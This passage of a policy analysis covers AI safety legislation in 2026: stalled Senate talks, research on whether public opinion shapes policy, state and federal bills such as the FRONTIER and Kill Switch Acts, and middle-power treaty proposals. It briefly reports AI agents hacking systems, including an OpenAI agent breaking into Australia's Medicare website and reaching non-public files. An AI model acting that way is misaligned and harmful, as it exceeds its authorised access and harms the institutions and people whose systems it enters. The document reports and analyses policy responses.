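| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation program | Introduced in 2025 | No |
| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" requirement | Introduced by late July | No |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar safety bill | No bill introduced | No |
| Sanders–Casar superintelligence ban | No bill introduced | Yes |

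Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, and asked for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face breach. Ten House members from both parties cited similar incidents when they asked leaders to speed up pending bills (ExecutiveGov).

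Most of the best-known advocates had been worried for some time. Lieu signed the extinction statement in 2023. Cruz called AI a "catastrophic risk" the day after Coxon resigned, but he recalled being shocked a year earlier when Elon Musk put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent. The resignation may have changed what Cruz was prepared to do more than what he believed. Sobel presented the British bill on the day Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it, although the July disclosures helped.

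AI companies' own actions make it harder to isolate the effect of the resignations. LaCasse notes that on September 9 OpenAI urged congressional offices to pass safety legislation. Several chief executives then called for slower development, and AI shares fell around the world on September 14. Legislators could now say that the companies wanted rules, but they had also seen how investors reacted to talk of a slowdown.

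### How long the attention lasted

The Senate negotiators ran out of time. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. By September 16, the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*), and by September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The House had been due to sit for only a few more days before a six-week recess. Three Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess until Congress had acted on AI (TRT Haber, *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*), but Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before it left.

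Besides the calendar, legislators had to contend with President Trump, who called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and suggested that existing law was sufficient. In September he signed an accord with the heads of the leading AI companies that relied mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). More than a dozen advocacy groups had told the Senate in a letter published by ARI (2026) that voluntary commitments were not enough and that the government should set binding standards, but even they did not ask for a limit on development.

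Legislators remained interested in AI after the election. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised that AI would be a top priority for the new majority, and Cruz hoped that the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. But much of the discussion was about who should be in charge of AI policy. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, and that Cruz objected to taking the subject away from existing committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel in their chamber to protect their own authority.

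Legislation on data centers made faster progress. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would not limit the AI systems that companies build. But at least one member of the new House, Michigan Democrat William Lawrence, called for a pause in AI development during a campaign built on opposition to local data centers.

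## Whether public concern becomes law

The Senate's safety talks stalled in September 2026, even though most Americans had told pollsters since at least 2023 that AI development should slow down. Popular proposals often fail in the United States. Political scientists have measured how often, but they disagree about whose opinions influence policy.

### How far policy follows opinion

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a particular change in national policy. They estimated support for each change among people at the middle of the income range and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded where organized interest groups stood and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

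The table gives the regression coefficients from their main results, as reprinted in a critique by Bashir (2015). A higher coefficient means that a group's support is more closely associated with the adoption of a policy.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

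Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. Average citizens seem to have influence when the analysis considers them alone, but that influence almost vanishes once other groups are included.

Affluent and average Americans mostly want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir generated artificial data with the same overlap, set the true influence of average citizens at about 0.4, and ran a similar regression. In more than a fifth of the trials, the regression put their influence at practically zero. A simple count also shows a much smaller gap. When at least 80 percent of middle-income Americans wanted a change, they got it 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent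 for the affluent. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that rich and middle-income Americans agreed more than 90 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the rich won only a little more often, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016).

In earlier work, Gilens tried to avoid the overlap between income groups' preferences by studying only policies on which two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

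| Kind of policy | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---:|---:|
| The affluent like it more | 20% | 30% |
| The affluent like it more | 40% | 40% |
| The poor like it more | 60% | 25% |
| The poor like it more | 80% | 35% |

Within each kind of policy, the chance of adoption is 10 points higher when support among the poor is 20 points higher. But a straight line fitted to all four rows is flat, as if the views of the poor made no difference.

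According to Enns, the views of rich and poor overlap too much for these data to show whether the two groups have equal influence. When Enns treated the public as a single group, public opinion and business interests predicted policy to a similar extent. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that this changes the political conclusions much, since proposals still passed more often when the affluent liked them more than the poor did.

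These data can't measure the influence of the AI industry's largest donors, such as venture capitalists who give $25 million to a super PAC. Enns puts the 90th percentile of family income at just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together.

### Why a majority is not enough

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state policy with what most people in each state wanted on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. National surveys include few people from small states, so Lax and Phillips estimated opinion there partly from the answers of similar people elsewhere. Greater support made a policy more likely, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time.

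Matsusaka (2024) compared legislators' votes on laws with their districts' votes on the same laws, using states where citizens can petition to force a referendum. The referendum results show what each district wanted without relying on a survey. Across 32 laws in nine states, legislators cast 4,094 votes and sided with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Legislators may follow their voters more closely on other bills, because laws that provoke a petition are unusually controversial.

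Legislators have more reason to follow the majority when voters are paying attention. Lax and Phillips found that policy was more likely to match public opinion on prominent issues, and *Democratic deficit on salient issues* examines this further for immigration and health care. AI ranks in the middle when voters rate many issues and near the bottom when they can choose only one, so legislators can more safely ignore the majority on AI than on the cost of living.

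Organized opposition can offset much of the effect of public support. The government adopted about 33 percent of the proposed changes in Gilens and Page's data. By Enns's estimates, a proposal's chance of adoption would rise from that level to about 48 percent if public support increased by a fifth of its full range. If the position of business groups then shifted against the proposal by a fifth of its own range, the chance would fall back to about 36 percent. This calculation treats statistical associations as cause and effect, and the data end two decades before ChatGPT, so it is only a rough guide to AI.

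Laws are hard to change, which helps whoever wants to keep them as they are. Even affluent people got only about half the changes they strongly favored. A limit on AI development would be a new law, so its opponents need only prevent a vote.

### What AI measures have required

In July 2025, legislative inertia helped supporters of AI regulation. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates support for regulation. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was going to lose. Senators were also voting to let states make their own rules, which even an opponent of strict AI laws could support.

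The dispute continued after the vote. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states with such laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Governors and legislators of both parties objected. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said an executive order could not block the states.

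The table sets out what the main measures required of developers. None of them is a development limit.

| Measure | Requirements for developers | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote, July 2025 | None | None |
| California S.B. 1047, vetoed 2024 | Safety plan, audits and the ability to shut a model down | Conditions on training, but no ceiling |
| California S.B. 53, enacted 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protections | No ceiling |
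| New York RAISE Act, enacted 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No ceiling |
| Federal executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | None |
| EU high-risk duties, postponed 2026 | Risk management and human oversight for uses such as hiring | None |

S.B. 1047 came closest to limiting frontier AI development. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down. The bill would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, but this rule did not apply to training, so a company could have built the model and kept it. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false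 sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Lawmakers also removed stricter provisions from bills before passing them. CSIS reports that California lawmakers added mandatory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. But Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in S.B. 315, which it approved in 2026. Later state laws can therefore be stricter than the first ones, though the Illinois law doesn't cap what a company may build.

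In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, some of which were due to take effect that August, to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so the delay made little difference to frontier training. But it shows that passing a law doesn't guarantee prompt enforcement. A development limit with a distant starting date would give companies years to lobby for a postponement.

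The American executive order was milder than officials had suggested it might be. After Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities in spring 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing such models only once they had been "proven safe". The order instead asked developers to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) nevertheless describes it as a larger federal intervention in the industry than any before it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by proposing mandatory outside testing.

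That same month the government went well beyond voluntary review and showed that it could take a frontier model off the market within days without a new law. Its export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public, and it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

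### What President Trump might sign

Trump's statements about AI risk have varied, but he has not endorsed binding limits. In September 2026 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

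These positions are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary commitments or powers that the president controls. That meaning would also fit the administration's actions in June, when it restricted particular models on its own authority but did not impose general duties on developers. If so, Trump might sign a bill giving the executive emergency powers over AI. A permanent ban on superintelligence would contradict what he told the United Nations.

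### The votes in the new Congress

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They can pass a bill in the House without any Republican votes, but not in the Senate. The table assumes that every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed if Democrats are united |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
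| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If every Democrat votes for it, a bill that Trump is willing to sign needs four Republican senators, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. If ten Senate Democrats opposed a ban on superintelligence, its supporters would need 14 Republican senators to end debate and 21 to override a veto. Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but this would not help a bill the president would veto.

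An analysis in the National Law Review suggests attaching AI provisions to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. A president can still veto such a bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and both houses overrode him within ten days. That bill had large majorities in both parties from the start, while a limit on AI development has far less support.

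The Democrats are also divided. The National Law Review finds that they agree on the need for guardrails but not on licensing, liability or taxes. Some want a federal agency to write safety standards, while others want to require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as banks do. Ami Fields-Meyer, a former Biden White House adviser, writes in The Contrarian that many Democratic officials remain beholden to interests behind data centers. Fields-Meyer wants the party to campaign on bold ideas that need little explanation. A ban on superintelligence would fit that description better than a system of licensed auditors, but it might frighten Democrats who prefer the auditors.

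The National Law Review expects attention to turn quickly to the 2028 presidential election, and thinks comprehensive legislation may still not pass without a major AI incident. Congressional committees can start investigating sooner, because they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

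### Three lesser measures

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

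The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it would also need a government-licensed organization to assess its safeguards continuously. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day. One continuing violation would therefore cost up to $365 million a year, which a company in the top tier could probably afford.

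Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Unlike the Sanders–Casar ban, the bill would therefore allow a developer to keep a model that might contribute to many deaths if its expected benefits were large enough.

One section would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend work on a model, including the developer's internal use, after finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. This power resembles the emergency directions in the British bill. But it applies to one model at a time, after the government has found a danger, so it wouldn't prevent other companies from starting larger training runs.

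Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law would not cover it, and neither would the emergency power.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, a provision aimed at laws such as S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act. The National Law Review notes that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed, so the provision could reduce support for the bill in the new Congress. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports similar objections to the broader draft that the bill came from.

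That draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to committee in July.

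The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is narrower. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so when a system could cause catastrophic harm. CSIS had found that shutdown requirements were losing support in the states, but its analysis ended in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

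Supporters present the bill as a way to keep building AI. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports Moran as saying that AI should keep advancing. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, compared shutdown systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. ControlAI also supports the bill but says more work is needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Broad support makes the bill easier to pass, but it also makes a vote for the bill weak evidence that a legislator would support limiting AI development.

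Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework of six principles. It calls for enforceable safety standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports. If the sponsors of the superintelligence ban reintroduce it and it goes to that committee again, Cantwell will have considerable influence over whether it gets a hearing.

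| Measure | Could it stop development? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | It could shut down a dangerous system | The crowded calendar |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, temporarily, for one model at a time | Limits on state laws |
| Cantwell's framework | No, at most it could block a release | Republican votes and a possible veto |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Yes, permanently above its ceiling | A probable veto and Democratic divisions |

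Like the ban, the first two would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, but they already have sponsors in both parties. The Kill Switch Act probably has the best prospects of the four because it costs developers relatively little and gives the executive a power that Trump might want, but the National Law Review gives the best odds to other bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and chip export controls. The ban has the worst prospects because it would probably need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

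### Why concern has not produced a limit

One explanation is that voters don't rank AI high enough to make legislators act. This was probably true during the Biden administration. Fields-Meyer recalls that the White House was writing AI policy without a real mandate, because the average American didn't yet know enough about the technology. The explanation is less convincing for 2026, when Democratic campaigns spent heavily on advertisements about AI and senators from both parties negotiated a safety bill. But much of that interest concerned data centers rather than more capable models.

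It is hard to argue that a minority of legislators has blocked a limit on AI development that most would accept, because no American legislature appears to have voted on one. The Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto help explain why there is no federal AI safety law of any kind, but they can't explain what happened in California. The legislature there has no such threshold and passed S.B. 1047, and Democrats held the two-thirds of seats needed to override Governor Newsom's veto but didn't override it. California's legislators had not overridden a governor for more than four decades, so custom may have held them back as much as doubts about the bill.

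Lesser measures may be enough to satisfy people who are worried about AI. This fits the behavior of legislators, who have repeatedly replaced strict proposals with transparency rules, but it fits public opinion less well. In October 2026, after California, New York and Illinois had all passed AI laws, 66 percent of registered voters still wanted more AI regulation, according to a poll cited by the National Law Review. Most of them probably didn't know what the state laws required, so they may have wanted rules that some states already had.

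The most plausible account combines the first and third explanations. Voters want more regulation but seldom choose a candidate because of it, so legislators can meet much of the demand with measures that companies will tolerate, and the rules of Congress delay even those measures.

Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and neither the Senate's 60-vote rule nor Trump's veto applies to state laws. If these states pass only transparency laws in 2027, those two obstacles can't be why they didn't go further. But California and New York would be better tests, because a state without a frontier developer has little to limit.

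A survey experiment could show whether weaker laws reduce public demand for a limit. Researchers would tell a random half of respondents that AI companies must already publish safety plans and pass outside audits, then ask everyone whether the government should forbid more powerful models. If support was much lower in the informed half, weaker laws would be satisfying some of the concern. The survey could also ask how much a candidate's position on a limit would affect respondents' votes, to measure how high a priority the issue is for them.

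A Senate vote to end debate on a limit would show most directly whether procedure was the obstacle. If 55 senators voted yes, the 60-vote rule would have blocked a majority that was ready to act, but if only 20 did, abolishing the rule would make no difference. If Democratic leaders never scheduled the vote, supporters in the House could try a discharge petition, which forces a bill out of committee once 218 members sign. The signatures are public, so even a failed petition would show how many members were willing to defy their leaders.

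## Countries without frontier developers

If Congress doesn't act, the first country to enact a development limit might be one without a frontier developer. Such a law would restrict almost no one at home, but the government might worry more about keeping access to American models.

### Where the group begins and ends

Australia belongs among the countries without frontier developers because no company there trains models near the frontier. Google DeepMind's parent company is American, but Britain does not belong in the group because a British limit could stop work in London and put British jobs at risk.

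France and Canada are harder to place because whether they have a developer to limit depends on how high the cap is. France has Mistral, which trains general-purpose models, and by mid-2025 at least one French model had been trained with more than 10^25 operations. Canada has Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Neither company is at the frontier, but either might hope to get there. A French cap at 10^25 operations would restrict a national company immediately, while a cap well above the largest American models would not restrict it for years.

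Even companies behind the frontier may dislike talk of strict rules. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, shared a panel with Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in September 2026. Gomez accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them" and dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as a "gut vibe check". He was not discussing a cap, which would affect Cohere later than its American rivals, but a government that regards Cohere as a national asset has a reason to listen to him.

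### Why they might act first

The companies that would lose most from a limit are based elsewhere. They can still lobby, but they employ few of a legislator's constituents, and in many countries they can't legally fund campaigns. A member of the Australian parliament who voted for a cap would have much less to fear than the member of Congress in the hypothetical election.

These countries are also exposed to accidents that start elsewhere. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and accessed non-public files, according to Global News. Australia had no say in how OpenAI built or tested that agent. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a slower danger, in which companies automate large parts of the US or Chinese economy and other countries lose diplomatic leverage because they have less to offer.

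The race model of Roussel and colleagues covers only two states that could each win, but it is easy to add a third country that can't. Suppose both superpowers race and the winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The third country then loses *D* with a probability of 15 percent and otherwise gets 1 − *W*, the loser's payoff. If both superpowers pause, it gets 1 − *W* for certain. The race therefore costs it

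0.15 × (1 − *W* + *D*)

With a winner's advantage of 0.7 and a catastrophe loss of 5, that is about 0.8, well over twice the 0.3 it would get from a joint pause. The superpowers also prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but when *D* is small, each does even better by racing while the other pauses. A country with no chance of winning has no such temptation and has a strong reason to want a pause, but the calculation doesn't show that it could bring one about. The calculation also leaves out whatever the country's people would lose by waiting longer for the benefits of AI.

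Diplomacy is the most obvious way to use that interest. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 20 countries issued a joint statement on frontier AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) names Canada, Finland, Norway, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey among them. The statement asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This wording would have states meet when a threshold is crossed, but would not require them to halt development. Enforcing a ban would require the same verification powers, though, so supporters of a limit could build on such an institution.

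A government that asks others to limit frontier AI development is more credible if it has already adopted a limit itself. That is perhaps the best practical argument for a domestic law in a country without frontier developers.

### Why they might wait

Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative member of Canada's House of Commons, raised the main objection in December 2025 by asking two witnesses whether other countries would take the lead and leave Canada behind if it slowed down. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of ControlAI, replied that stopping would not hurt Canada, because a superintelligence would endanger whichever country built it (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2025).

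That reply explains why a ban would do Canada little harm, but it doesn't show that a ban would protect anyone. A system built in California could harm Canadians even if Canada had a ban. A Canadian ban would matter more if the United States adopted a limit first, because developers might then look for another country with cheap electricity and no limit. Countries without developers could prevent such moves by adopting limits in advance, but few legislators would win votes by doing so.

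Governments also fear losing access to American technology, as foreign users lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026. Canada depends on American companies for both computing and models. The federal government invested $240 million in a data center for Cohere in Ontario, and Cohere hired an American company, CoreWeave, to run it. Jim Balsillie, who used to run BlackBerry, objects in Global News' *Canada hasn't yet left the 'locker room' in AI race, experts warn* that the data there now falls under the US Cloud Act, which can oblige American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

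This dependence could also be an argument for a limit, because a country that can't count on getting the next American model gives up less by asking that nobody build it. But a minister in a country whose hospitals and banks already run on American software is more likely to think about what Washington could take away now.

Many of these countries still hope to build their own AI industry. Balsillie told a parliamentary committee that AI was a race and that Canada hadn't "gotten out of the locker room". In February 2026, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* argued for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let countries develop and use AI in line with their own interests. Japan's 2025 AI law contains no prohibitions or penalties, and Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* traces it to a fear of economic decline and of missing out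 on AI. Such hopes can affect legislation even if they are unrealistic, because a finance minister who has just paid for a national data center will not want to tell investors that the country may cap what they can train there.

### Pressure from Washington

The United States has already used trade pressure to fight foreign rules on technology. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

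Relations between the two countries then got worse. Canada pulled out of trade talks in August 2026, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, and the United States later banned imports of some Canadian products for reasons unrelated to AI. The Canadian government could conclude that it can't risk another quarrel, or that it has little goodwill left to lose.

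How strongly Washington would react probably depends on the kind of limit. A digital services tax takes money from American companies on every sale, whereas a cap on training inside Canada would cost them almost nothing and give Washington less to retaliate against. Britain's bill, however, could stop work at a Google subsidiary. Trump's objection at the United Nations was to a global scheme of control, which suggests that a country would attract more hostility by campaigning for a treaty than by quietly passing a domestic ban, even though the treaty is the measure that might reduce the danger.

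The G20's principles on AI, from September 2026, when the United States held the presidency, advise governments against creating new AI regulators. The principles aren't binding, and a country could follow them and still adopt a limit by giving the enforcement powers to an existing ministry, as the British bill does with the Home Secretary. But reluctant ministers can cite them. In the same month, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended the opposite in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which calls for new legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems and for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Alex Sobel, who sponsored the superintelligence bill, chairs the committee.

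### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

Most plans for an international limit begin with the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed. Barnett co-wrote it, and its main elements are those of the plan described earlier: a cap on training runs, monitoring of AI chips and continued use of existing models. Scher and colleagues think it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

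ControlAI and the AI safety company Conjecture have designed an agreement that middle powers could start on their own. Middle powers here are countries that have diplomatic and economic weight but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. The agreement is meant to push other countries to join a verification system like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, members would not have to penalize anyone, so a country could join without immediately provoking Washington or Beijing.

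After that, members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. Penalties would increase as an outsider moved closer to superintelligence, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which kinds of research triggered which response, and all members would act together so that no country faced retaliation alone.

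In the most extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. The designers hope members would never need to do this. As the group grew, the disadvantages of staying outside would increase, and each superpower could damage its rival by joining, so both might eventually prefer to join.

The population threshold is harder to reach than the GDP threshold. By rough current figures, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together produce about 30 percent of the world's GDP, well above the minimum, but have only about 9 percent of its people. Adding India alone would take them past 20 percent. Without India, they would need a group like Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Mexico and South Africa. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Indians preferred international AI rules to national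 ones, which is encouraging for the plan. But support for regulating AI, though still substantial, was lowest in India and South Africa.

The trade restrictions also undermine one of the best arguments for a limit, that it would leave existing services alone. Most of the leading models are American. If the United States did not join the treaty, members would have to restrict imports of AI services that their voters used every day. A Canadian accountant, for example, could lose access to a chatbot under a treaty meant to limit future systems. Members might exempt older models, but a generous exemption would remove much of the pressure on other countries to join.

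Export controls would hurt outsiders only if the coalition's members made something those outsiders needed, as a few middle powers do. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialized memory that AI chips use. A coalition of Canada, Australia and Norway would have very little like this to withhold. The plan therefore depends heavily on a handful of countries whose companies earn a lot from the AI boom.

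Critics also argue that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses to get superintelligence first if they thought it was two to five years away. The United States could also press members one at a time, offering each a private deal to leave early. A defender of the plan agrees that this is a serious problem and suggests heavy penalties for leaving. Even so, he or she thinks the agreement would hold only if leaders really believed that superintelligence would destroy their countries or leave them dependent.

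Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, is more dismissive in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He sees no way that the American government would let any other country dictate its AI policy, because resisting foreign pressure would be too easy a political win at home. He does credit the plan with being honest about what it would require, which on his reading includes threatening to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure.

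Leicht's objection is strongest against the later stages. International law recognizes self-defense against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. But the first stage requires much less, since signing would have no immediate consequences. A country could join just to take a position, so early signatures would be weak evidence that members would impose an embargo.

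### Building frontier models together

Leicht would prefer middle powers to secure a place in the AI economy. He thinks countries without frontier models will otherwise suffer disruption from AI and get few of its benefits, and may eventually be too weak to refuse American demands on unrelated matters such as territory or military bases. The only certain protection would be to build a frontier model of their own.

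In 2026 he estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. It would need some three million of Nvidia's top chips. In the best case the members would be the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. Their combined GDP is roughly $35 trillion, so $125 billion a year would be about 0.36% of it. If they split the cost in proportion to GDP, Canada would owe about $8 billion a year. Canada has committed $150 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is trying to develop safer AI.

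The project would face some of the same difficulties as the treaty. Washington could retaliate with tariffs, block the chip exports or cut off the American coding tools that engineers would need at the start. The members would have to threaten to withhold chip-making machines or memory in return. Leicht doubts that any finance ministry would pay for the project and thinks it probably won't happen.

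As a fallback, he recommends that countries specialize in things that would stay scarce if intelligence became cheap, such as advanced manufacturing, and host data centers for American companies in exchange for guaranteed access to those companies' models. Chatham House likewise advises countries with existing industrial strengths to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Forethought, a research organization, also favors investing in factories, robots and semiconductors, but advises middle powers against developing frontier AI because catching up with the United States looks very hard.

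A joint project would also end these countries' current political advantage. Once taxpayers had put $500 billion into a frontier developer, its staff, suppliers and creditors would all have reason to oppose a cap, as would the governments that had borrowed the money. The fallback would have some of the same effect, because a country that depends on income from data centers for American companies will want those companies to keep growing.

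The two sides agree on restricting automated AI research. Leicht considers a ban on superintelligence too vague to apply but thinks governments could ban closed loops in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement, because officials would have almost no chance of monitoring such loops. ControlAI's draft for Britain contains a similar rule. A middle power that wanted a development limit with relatively wide support could start with this one, because it would restrict hardly any work now under way in most of these countries.

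### Canada

Outside Britain and the United States, ControlAI has found the most support in Canada, where it launched a campaign in June 2026 with the backing of 33 politicians from several parties. ControlAI asks them to support a statement that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That is a more specific commitment than the British statement, which calls only for binding regulation, but it doesn't mention a Canadian law.

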